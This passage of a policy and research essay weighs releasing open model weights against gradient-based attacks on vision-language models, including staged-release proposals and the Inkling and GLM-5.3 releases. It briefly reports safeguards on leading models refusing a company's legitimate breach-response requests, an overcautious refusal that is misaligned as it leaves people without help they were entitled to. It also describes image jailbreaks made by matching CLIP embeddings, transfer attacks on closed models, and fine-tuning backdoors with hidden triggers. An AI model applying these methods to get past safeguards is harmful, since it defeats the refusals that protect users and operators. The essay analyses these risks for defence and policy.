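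*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) gives some support for a shared mechanism. Suppressing an internal signal linked to refusal in Qwen3-VL, LLaVA and Phi-3-Vision led the models to answer picture questions they had previously declined. The questions came from a standard set about everyday photographs, so the result provides little evidence about help with harmful requests.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from audio. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same harmless material, once as recordings and once as transcripts, then tested them on harmful spoken requests. The table gives the share of these requests that got a harmful answer from versions trained on a quarter of the material.

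| Model | Before fine-tuning | After text fine-tuning | After audio fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 2.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 16.4% | 9.4% |

Fine-tuning on harmless text weakened refusals of spoken requests in one model and strengthened them in the other. Roh and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two models pass sound to the language model. The weakening shows that fine-tuning can erode refusals by accident. Training on harmful transcripts would probably weaken refusals more in both models, but Roh and colleagues did not test this.

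Fine-tuning on images also changes a model's answers to text-only questions less than its answers to questions with images. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained the smaller Gemma 3 model (4 billion parameters) on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions, and another model scored the worst of three answers from 0 (harmless) to 100. The average score was 70.7 for questions with an image and 41.2 for text-only questions. After the lightest fine-tuning they tried, the averages were 39.1 and 1.2, so a text-only check would have found almost nothing wrong.

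Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.1 when only 10% of the training data was harmful. The score and its margin of error are the same as those they report for the lightest fine-tuning, so one of the two results may be a mistake.

Some vision-language models already refuse few harmful images, so an attack has little refusal behavior to remove. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that training a language model to handle images can make it forget its safety training, and that fine-tuning on a modest set of safety examples with images largely restores it. In tests by Li and colleagues, nine of ten models refused less than 26% of the time when a harmful image came with a harmless question.

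This doesn't matter much to an attacker with their own copy of the model, because they can fine-tune on images or recordings as well as on text. It matters more to the developer, because a team that fine-tunes and tests a multimodal model only on text could badly underestimate the worst case.

### Where the argument stops working

The argument is strong when the attacker and the user are the same person, running their own copy of the model. It is weaker for models too large for most people to run. Someone who uses such a model through a hosting company can't change its weights, so a jailbreak image could still be useful to them, though they could instead look for a host that offers an altered version.

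This argument fails when the attacker has to fool a system that somebody else runs. Suppose a company uses a released model, unchanged, to read invoices that customers send in as pictures. An attacker can download the same weights and fine-tune them, but that doesn't change the company's copy. The attacker can only send the company a picture, and can use the gradient to work out how to alter that picture so that it fools the model.

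The inequality at the start of the argument does not limit the risk in the invoice case, because it compares the same harm on both sides. The harm in this case is a false payment or a leaked file, and the attacker never asks the model for dangerous knowledge. A model could score zero on every biology and hacking test, even after malicious fine-tuning, and still misread an altered invoice. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resist instructions that an attacker hides in its input, but the malicious fine-tuning study did not measure whether that training worked.

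Fine-tuning uses gradients, so people who say it sets the worst case already count gradient access as a risk. They disagree with the other side mainly about whether using gradients to alter inputs needs a separate test.

"Gradient access" also only loosely describes what an attacker gains from having their own copy. The edit that ended refusals in the OLMo and Qwen models needed the weights but no gradients. *Compositional Unalignment* describes an attack that needs a single backward pass and changes neither the weights nor the input. Even if a developer could withhold gradients while publishing everything else, it would still lose its safeguards. For the company reading invoices, the gradient that matters is the one with respect to the pixels, and malicious fine-tuning tests don't measure what an attacker can do with it.

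## The case that one more release adds little risk and helps defenders

Publishing a new model makes it easier for an attacker to fool a company's invoice reader only if the new model's gradients work better than those the attacker can already get. Supporters of open release argue that attackers can usually get equally effective gradients from the many image-processing models that are already public. They add that people who audit and defend AI systems need gradients too.

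### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the usual way to judge such claims. They define marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. Their method borrows from computer security and has six steps. They designed it for misuse such as phishing and disinformation, and none of their seven examples is an attack on another AI system, but the steps fit the invoice case well enough:

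1. Identify the threat. An outsider with one good graphics card sends the company an altered invoice, so that the model reads the wrong bank account.
2. Estimate the risk without the release. Fraudsters already forge invoices, and they can already prepare altered images on older open models.
3. List the existing defences. The company may phone a supplier before it pays into a new account.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Here that means measuring how much more often the altered invoice works when the attacker has the new weights.
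5. Judge how easily defenders could respond, for example by hardening the model or having a person approve large payments.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether the attacker knows which model the company uses.

The marginal risk depends heavily on the threat. Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers have long had tools for this and defenders can use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models increased the danger, though they could still be right about the danger itself.

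NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, used a similar test in a report on open-weight models. It counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed weights, from other technologies and smaller models, and from weights that are already public. The comparison with public weights matters most for gradients. NTIA also warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to publish another.

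Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It covers only known threats, and it doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of release or the drawbacks of withholding the model.

### Encoders that are already public

In 2021, OpenAI published CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Many developers have since used its vision encoder in their own vision-language models, and anyone can compute its gradients.

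An attacker may need only the vision encoder's gradients. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) recorded the numbers that CLIP produced for a picture of something forbidden, then optimised a harmless-looking image until CLIP produced nearly the same numbers. They gave this image to a vision-language model with a vague, harmless question, and the model took the missing subject from the image. The search never used the language model's gradients and took 10 to 15 minutes per image on a modest graphics card.

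The researchers collected 6,400 answers from two open models, covering eight kinds of forbidden content, and three people judged whether each answer was harmful. The most effective kind of image succeeded 87% of the time on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. When the researchers optimised images to match CLIP's embedding of a written phrase instead of a picture, fewer than 1% of attempts worked. CLIP's text and image embeddings are far apart, so the embeddings of these images were probably unlike any the models had learned to handle.

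This is strong evidence that one more release adds little risk, but only for some models. LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2 both use CLIP's encoder as their first stage, so the attackers already had a copy of it. Publishing the rest of LLaVA gave them little extra help with this attack. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba started from the SigLIP 2 encoder and trained it further, so an attacker had only a related encoder until the release provided the exact one. Gemma 4 has no separate encoder, so an attacker could not have found its first stage in an existing public encoder.

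Public encoders also help attackers fool closed models whose encoders are secret. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked five recent commercial models using only models that were already public. About two-thirds of the time, the commercial models described an image as something close to a different picture that the researchers had chosen (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*).

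Attackers can also run automated searches for attacks using only a closed service's answers. If a closed model's weights leak, whoever obtains them gets the same gradients that a release would provide.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer is about to publish a new vision-language model. Its testers make two sets of altered images, one using only models that are already public and the other using those models plus the new weights. The numbers in this example are invented.

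| Target | Success with existing models | Success with the new weights added | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's closed model | 75% | 77% | 2 points |
| A product built on the new weights | 10% | 80% | 70 points |

The same release gives attackers almost no help against one target and a great deal against the other. Readers who look only at the first row will conclude that withholding the weights is pointless, while those who look only at the second will conclude that publishing them is reckless.

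However, a small percentage-point increase in successful attacks on a very popular service can do more harm than a large increase on a niche product. If attackers sent 100,000 altered images to the closed model and 1,000 to the product, the release would add 2,000 successful attacks on the closed model and 700 on the product.

The 70 points also depend on what the business would have used otherwise. The table compares the same product with and without the attacker having the weights, which is the right comparison if the developer would otherwise have offered the model as a hosted service. But if the developer had kept the model in-house, the business would have had to choose something else, perhaps an older open model that attackers could also download. If altered images fooled that model 80% of the time too, the release would add nothing to this business's risk. If the business had instead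 used the closed model in the first row, the release would raise its risk by 5 points, from 75% to 80%.

### Testing with and without the new weights

A developer could replace the invented numbers with real ones before publishing. Its testers would make one set of images using the best existing open models and a second set using those models plus the new one, with the same starting pictures and computing budget for each. They would then try both sets on other companies' closed models (with permission), the developer's own closed models, and sample products fine-tuned from the new weights.

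They would also need a control, because adding almost any model to the set may help an attacker. A third set should include an older open model in place of the new one. If the second and third sets do equally well, the new weights have added nothing that attackers lacked.

Small effects take many images to detect. With independent groups, the testers would need about 7,100 images in each group for an 80% chance of distinguishing 75% from 77% at the usual significance level. Jia and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of images for each target in their main tests, which would leave an uncertainty of nearly 4 points either way. Using the same starting pictures in each group should reduce that uncertainty. A few dozen images would be enough to detect the 70-point effect.

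A test might also find no added risk from a new release because the attack was poor. An attacker can always ignore the new weights, so having them can't weaken the best possible attack. But testers who combine models badly may get worse results with more of them. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that with common search methods, the gradients of many models increasingly cancelled each other out.

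The developer is well placed to run this test because it has the weights before anyone else. NTIA points out that most research on open models uses models that are already public, so evidence of a new risk may arrive too late to affect the release.

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind for a particular release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. Some studies of attack methods come close, because they vary the number or type of surrogate models.

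Liu and colleagues prepared images on between 1 and 64 image classifiers and tested them on classifiers they had left out. The success rate S rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, T:

> S = a × log T + c

Here a and c are constants that depend on the target and the attack. Under this rule, each doubling of T adds the same amount. Suppose a doubling adds 10 points, which is another invented number. Going from one surrogate to two then adds 10 points, but going from 64 to 65 adds only about 0.2. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) had already found that adding surrogates helped, using 4, 10 and 20 of them in an attack on image classifiers that also used the target's answers.

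This supports the claim that one more release adds little risk to an unrelated target. But the formula gives an average over randomly chosen surrogates, and a new model that closely resembles the target could add far more. When Liu and colleagues tested their images on three open vision-language models, success still rose with the number of surrogates, but at very different rates across the three.

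*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares types of surrogate model. The attack used three surrogates: CLIP, a small vision-language model, and an encoder trained only on images. Removing any of them lowered the success rate, and removing CLIP lowered it most. Substituting a larger vision-language model helped, while a newer image-only encoder made little difference and SigLIP 2 did worse than the older CLIP.

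A newer release is therefore not necessarily a better tool for attackers. But these tests replaced one model with another, and a real attacker could keep CLIP and add SigLIP 2. Neither study tested the case in the second row of the table, where a product runs on the same weights the attacker has obtained.

### What auditors can do with gradients

The argument that a release helps defenders starts from the limits of testing a model only through its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so a model that passes may still fail on one nobody thought to try. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. Zou and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether Claude 2 itself or a filter in its chat interface had stopped their attacks.

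An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to search for the model's worst-case behavior. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks do the same search indirectly, using gradients that are estimated or taken from another model.

An auditor with the weights can also alter the model's internal activations without finding an input that would produce them. Activations are continuous even when the input is text, so gradients work well on them. If the model stays safe under these changes, the auditor has more reason to trust it on untested inputs.

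Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. By asking questions, the auditor can only collect answers that do or don't seem to pander. With access to the model's internal values, the auditor can check whether they contain any information about the user's politics. If they don't, the model has nothing to base the pandering on. This is an ideal case, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are still imperfect.

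They also concede that some attacks without gradients work about as well on language models as those with gradients, and that attacks written by people are among the most effective. Attacks with and without gradients tend to find different failures, so a thorough auditor would use both.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the case for less access. Black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, but it shows how the system really behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. On this view, anyone who wants more access should explain which situations require it. Testing with altered images is a good candidate, because an image has so many values to adjust that an auditor without gradients could easily miss an attack that someone with the weights would find.

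### Hardening a model

Gradients are also central to adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on attacks against itself. In its basic form, the developer solves this problem:

> minimise over w the average of [ max over d of L(w, x + d, y) ], with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel value i

As before, w is the weights, x is an image, d is a change of at most e to each pixel value, and y is the correct answer. The inner part is an attack that looks for the change that makes the correct answer least likely. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model still gets the answer right. If the attack takes ten steps, each round needs eleven backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

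A business that runs an open-weight model can harden its own copy or replace the vision encoder with one that somebody else has hardened. Researchers have published hardened versions of CLIP, including TeCoA and FARE. Others can then look for ways to break them, and *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) includes both among its targets. A business that rents a closed model has to wait for the provider to harden it.

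This protection is only partial. When Liu and colleagues tested two adversarially trained image classifiers, using many surrogates still raised the attack's success rate by more than 20%.

Open weights also let researchers repeat each other's work. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire their closed models, which makes earlier experiments on them impossible to reproduce. Published weights stay the same as long as someone keeps a copy, so researchers can try new attacks and defences on the exact model others used.

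### The companies' letter of July 2026

Much of the technology industry now makes the defensive argument in public. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24, had signatures from more than 270 companies and organisations by August 3. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined within days, although most of their models are closed.

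The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall the weights once they are released and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, while open models let many teams find and repair flaws.

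Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, it published its own position, in which it warned about cyberattacks and biological attacks but said it had never called for a ban on open-weight models (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

The letter is a policy statement from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, and it offers no evidence about gradients or altered images. Its comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. When someone finds a flaw in a program, a programmer can usually fix it, and everyone who installs the update is protected. Finding an image that fools a model doesn't lead to a similar repair. Zingg and colleagues found no easy and reliable repair for language models, and many attacks still work after adversarial training.

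Supporters of open release have to apply the marginal test to benefits as well as risks, as NTIA does. If attackers gain little from a new model because CLIP and its successors are already public, researchers who study attacks in general also gain little, since they can use the same older models. The defenders who gain most from a new release are those protecting products built on it, and attackers also gain most against those products.

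### Small additions accumulate

Critics object that a series of small risks can become a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem. Each release looks acceptable compared with the one before it, but also raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each added 2 percentage points to an attack's success rate, the rate would rise from 55% to 75%, yet each developer could truthfully say that its own contribution was small.

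Under the rule that Liu and colleagues found, and again assuming that each doubling of the number of surrogates adds 10 points to the success rate, one more surrogate adds about 0.2 points when 64 are already available. But 64 more add 10 points, as much as going from one surrogate to two. The rule can't hold forever, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but it shows how a long series of negligible additions can matter.

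One remedy is to compare each new model with what was public on a fixed date as well as with what is public now. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly advises developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release. Total risk doesn't have to grow, however. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

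A fixed baseline measures the combined effect of many releases, but not the effect of one developer's restraint. If the other nine developers publish anyway, holding back one model makes a difference of at most 2 points. Accumulation is therefore a better argument for common rules than for one company acting alone.

Hedlin (2026) makes a similar point about countries in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so he thinks an American ban would leave the world using models that the United States did not help make safer. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. Resistance to altered images could be one of those standards.

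### Access without publication

Developers might be able to give defenders access to gradients without giving it to everyone. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have deeper access, and describe how they could get it through a controlled interface or at the developer's offices, without the weights being published. Their paper is therefore good evidence that gradients are valuable to auditors, but much weaker evidence for open release.

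Supporters of open release can answer that such access depends on the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues themselves say that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers have strong incentives to limit what outsiders see. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models could only send inputs and read outputs, and had limited documentation. Anyone can study an open-weight model, including people its developer would rather keep out.

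Controlled access also isn't enough for a business that wants to harden the model it runs, because the business has to change the weights. But if the developer offered the model only as a hosted service, attackers wouldn't have the exact weights either, so the business would have less to defend against.

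## The case for granting gradient access in stages

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can let a few testers compute gradients, then extend that access to a larger group of approved users, and publish only if neither group finds anything alarming. Supporters expect these early users to find weaknesses while the developer can still fix them or withhold the weights.

The developer's control ends on the day the weights go public, so staging is only useful if somebody learns or repairs something before then.

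### Four proposals, from GPT-2 to research access

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It published the model in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November. Each release included the complete weights, so anyone could compute that version's gradients, and the stages limited only how capable the available model was. OpenAI released the largest version after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

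Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers keep a powerful model's weights and let people use the model mainly through a cloud service. Shevlane wrote about controlling use in general rather than about gradients, but he wanted developers to stop users from modifying or reverse-engineering a model. Gradients help users do both, so his argument gives developers a reason to be careful about granting access to them.

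Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) uses "gradient" in its everyday sense of a slope. Her scale has six steps: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. It has no separate step for access to gradients in the mathematical sense, which comes with downloading the model. Solaiman and colleagues later added that such a scale shows what a developer has made available, which can differ a lot from what people can actually use.

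*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, comes closest to a proposal about gradients. They reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers to learn what access different studies need. These needs varied greatly by field, so they recommended research interfaces that give each project the minimum access it requires. Under that rule, a team testing a model against altered images would get gradients, while a team surveying the political opinions it expresses might get only its answers.

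### How the intermediate steps work

A hosted fine-tuning service computes gradients but usually doesn't return them to the user. The user sends training examples, the provider's computers calculate how each weight should change, and the user can then use the altered model. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* describes one such service, Tinker, which lets people do many kinds of machine-learning research without direct access to the model. Redwood, which had early access to Tinker, thinks AI companies could use similar services so that fewer of their own staff handle sensitive weights, which would make theft less likely.

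A provider could also return gradients for the input. The user would send an image and a target answer, get back one number per pixel value, adjust the image and send it again. A ten-step attack would take ten requests, though attacks on language models usually take many more steps.

With on-site access, auditors work on the developer's own machines, in a secure room or through a locked-down connection. They can run any test but can't take the weights away.

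The intermediate step that gives the most access is to let vetted users download the model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) suggest copying the rules of medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers and require them to protect it against leaks.

| Access | Attacks it still permits | What the developer can log | Whether it can be withdrawn |
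|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training away refusals, and gradient-free searches using the model's answers | Training data, requests and answers | Yes, except for any altered model the user has downloaded |
| Hosted gradients for inputs | Gradient attacks on images and audio | Every image, target and gradient | Yes, but finished images keep working |
| On-site audit | All of them, on the developer's machines | Everything done there, and every file taken out | Yes, but auditors keep what they learned |
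| Download for vetted users | All of them, unobserved | Who downloaded the model, and when | Only by contract |

Logs of hosted gradient use do little to help a developer tell an attacker from an honest auditor, because both send a long run of nearly identical pictures with the same target answer. The developer therefore has to decide whom to trust before it opens the account.

Fine-tuning data can mislead a reviewer too. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes attacks in which the training examples look harmless and the altered model behaves well until it receives a trigger that only the attacker knows. The paper's remedy is an AI auditor that examines the training data and can catch such attacks before deployment.

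Withdrawing gradient access stops new attacks, but adversarial images that an attacker has already made still work against products that run the same weights. The developer could retrain the vision encoder before publishing the weights, which would probably stop many of these images from working, but it would then have to test the new encoder as well.

Gradients also reveal information about the model itself. In the toy model near the start, the gradient was the list of weights, so a single reply from a hosted service would expose the whole model. Real vision-language models are more complex, but each gradient still reveals far more than a few sentences of text would, and an attacker could use many gradients to train a surrogate. A developer who offers gradient access should therefore limit the number of requests, even for trusted users.

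Vetted downloads have a poor record. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. The risk grows quickly with the number of users. If each has a chance p of leaking the weights, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak among n users is:

> chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each user independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten users and 63% with a hundred. A single leak is enough to make weights meant for vetted users public, without the documentation or warning that a planned release would bring.

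### Inkling: a plan for stages, and a model that skipped most of them

Thinking Machines, an American company led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released Inkling on July 15, 2026. The model takes text, images and audio. It uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, according to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues for widening access in stages. People need to work with capable models to build defences against them, but every widening of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The company therefore proposes steps such as monitored hosted access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. At each step, the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that is too risky to publish today may become safe enough later, once defences have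 improved.

Inkling's release was barely staged. Outside testers had early access, but the public got the weights and the hosted fine-tuning service at the same time. Thinking Machines reasoned that Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the main question was whether its weights would add materially to the risk from existing open models. Its smaller sibling, Inkling-Small, came closer to a staged release. The company previewed it on July 15 and released it on July 30, the date given in Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

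Thinking Machines ran its own tests of the Inkling models for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry, nuclear science and hacking, and for ordinary misuse, including misuse of the model as an agent. Another set of tests paired harmful requests with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, as text, images and audio. The Inkling models did about as well as other open-weight models on all of these tests.

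Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested how the model handled conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to get it to show dangerous skills in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

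The third part was a study that fine-tuned the models to find the worst they could do, much like OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. According to the model card, testers also used versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed to estimate its abilities without safeguards. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. But it found that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests that were indirect or framed as role-play, and it advised businesses to add their own filters.

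This assessment was broad by the standards of open-weight releases, and Thinking Machines explicitly asked whether Inkling's ability to handle several kinds of input, including images, could make harmful skills easier to use. But the test with look-alikes measures whether a model can tell a harmful picture from a harmless one. A model could do well on it and still be manipulated by a harmless-looking picture whose pixels a program has adjusted. The model card mentions no gradient attack on images, and the company's list of the outside testers' tasks doesn't include one.

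According to its model card, Inkling encodes images in patches but converts audio into discrete tokens. An attacker with the weights can probably follow the gradient straight back to the pixels. For audio, they would need a substitute for the step that picks the tokens, like the one Rando and colleagues used for images on Chameleon. A few weeks of such testing could have shown a developer whether that difference made audio any safer.

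Inkling is also a case where a hosted service may not be a smaller step than a download. At least for fine-tuning, the hosted service, Tinker, may put gradients within reach of more people than the published weights do. The uncompressed model needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory, for example on 16 of Nvidia's H200 processors. Those would cost about $512,000 at the $32,000 apiece that Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025, and computing gradients would need even more memory. Attackers can rent such machines, but Tinker users don't need them.

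In August, after releasing Inkling's weights, Thinking Machines offered grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*). The findings can inform the next release, but the company can't recall copies of Inkling that people have already downloaded.

### GLM-5.3: two weeks between launch and weights

The Chinese developer Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 when it announced the model on August 14, 2026, because it was worried about the model's ability to hack. According to the model's Hugging Face page, this ability grew faster than Z.AI expected as the company scaled up the last phase of training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from real software flaws, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, released two months earlier.

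Z.AI promised in its launch announcement to "release the weights in two weeks after launch" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). In a statement on X, the company wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needed an "open shield". In the same statement, it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

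Z.AI planned to give the model first to a small group of launch partners and expand the group over time, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. It would complete its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards before publishing the weights. Only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions, through a "trusted access" programme.

According to Z.AI's account in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. The company then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights once the evaluations were complete. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework with Z.AI, so neither his comment nor the account is independent.

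The partners' findings are much less clear. The Hugging Face page lists GLM-5.3's hacking scores but no results from the two weeks of evaluation, so readers can't tell whether the partners found a problem or whether the published weights differ from those Z.AI launched with. The page shows 410,074 downloads in one month.

Z.AI told Reuters about three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so a downloaded copy does not include the other two. It also lacks the restriction on sensitive functions, unless Z.AI removed those functions from the published version.

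Outsiders also had useful gradients throughout the two weeks, because GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June. An attacker preparing inputs to use against the hosted GLM-5.3 was therefore in a grey-box position.

None of this tested gradient attacks on images. Z.AI delayed the release because of concerns about hacking, and the Hugging Face page lists no image tests. GLM-5.3 Flash, a multimodal model with 320 billion parameters, is more relevant. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI first offered Flash anonymously on hosting platforms under the name Ox Alpha, then revealed what it was and published the weights. This was a hosted stage of a sort, but businesses trying the model couldn't have known that its weights would soon be public. Z.AI does not seem to have published any gradient tests of Flash either.

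### Tiers based on demonstrated safety

Thinking Machines and Z.AI each decided how much evidence was enough. *Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels that also appeared as a paper in February 2026, proposes basing much of that decision on shared standards. Government AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biosecurity to define risk thresholds and tests, and a model's results would determine how openly the developer could share it.

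Most models would stay fully open. If a leading model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without them.

The scheme has an advantage over a company acting alone, because one developer's staged release achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic treated its closed Claude Opus 4 as a possible aid to weapons development, while the updated open-weight DeepSeek R1 scored higher on general benchmarks and came with few restrictions. General benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the comparison is rough, but a user turned away by one company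 could go to the other.

The vetted download is the hardest tier to build. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that limiting weights to verified users would need "careful new design". They also point out that the medical databases are only an analogy. Leaked medical records expose the people in them, whereas leaked weights give everyone a working copy of the tool. Sandboxes avoid that danger, but researchers could use one to test for image attacks only if its operator lets them compute gradients.

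### What testers can repair before the weights go out

A stage is worth its cost if testers are likely to find a serious weakness and somebody can then do something about it. Let q be the chance that they find one, r the share of its harm that the warning allows people to prevent, H the harm if nobody acts, and c the cost of waiting. Then the developer should wait if:

> q × r × H > c

Hacking skills score well on this test because r can be high. A partner who uses the model to find a flaw in a program can get it fixed before attackers have the model, and the fix stays in place after the weights are public. According to Axios, Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical.

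For altered images, r is probably much lower, because a tester who finds an image that fools the model has no similar patch to offer. As an invented example, suppose testers have a 50% chance of finding a serious weakness in either case, and a warning prevents 80% of the harm from a software flaw but only 10% of the harm from an altered image. Waiting then prevents 40% of H for the software flaw and 5% for the altered image. A stage that worked well for GLM-5.3's hacking skills might therefore do little about image attacks.

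Before publishing the weights, the developer could still harden the encoder, tell businesses not to let the model approve payments alone, or warn a rival whose closed model is fooled by the same images. It could also decide not to publish. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* advises developers to re-test the affected parts of a model when its release mode changes, and the move from hosted access to a download would be a good time to run gradient attacks on images.

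Two weeks is a short time to test a model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2 and finished 22 days after its release (CAISI (2026)). Z.AI's partners had less time with GLM-5.3, although they may have worked faster because they concentrated on hacking. A developer that wanted to harden an encoder, test it again and let other companies respond would probably need months.

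### Cost, gatekeeping and delay

Every intermediate step costs more than a plain download. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to pay for the infrastructure, monitor its use and keep it running. A company that already sells hosted access can absorb much of this cost, but a university group that publishes a model may have no hosted service. Strict staging rules for every model would therefore favour large companies, which is a good reason to apply them only to the most capable models.

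Critics also object to developers choosing who gets access. When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, it argued that a few closed-model companies should not control advanced defensive tools that small security teams and open-source programmers need. In June it had gone further and objected to access that somebody could revoke at any moment. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) reports that the June statement came one day after a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models from every customer. Staging improves safety mainly because access can be withdrawn, but a business that depends on the model may see this as the main risk.

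Letting developers choose their own testers could also distort the evidence. Developers may avoid the testers most likely to embarrass them, and testers who want to be invited back have a reason to be gentle. Publishing the findings along with the weights and letting an outside body choose some of the testers would both help.

Delay can hurt defenders as well as attackers. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach of its systems involving OpenAI's models, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. A company under attack can't wait for someone to approve its application for access. Thinking Machines accepts part of this objection, saying that stages must move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to remain relevant.

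The case for delay is stronger for image attacks on products built from the new weights. Few businesses can build such products until the weights are public, so waiting leaves few defenders unprotected. Delay mainly hurts businesses that want to use the model and researchers who want to study it. In the meantime, a hosted service that gives approved users access to gradients would meet many of the researchers' needs.

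## Do jailbreak images made on open models work on closed ones?

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model for misuse is limited to what that model can do. To get harmful help from a more capable closed model, they have to get past its refusals without access to its weights. They could use an open model's gradients to make a jailbreak image, then upload it to the closed service.

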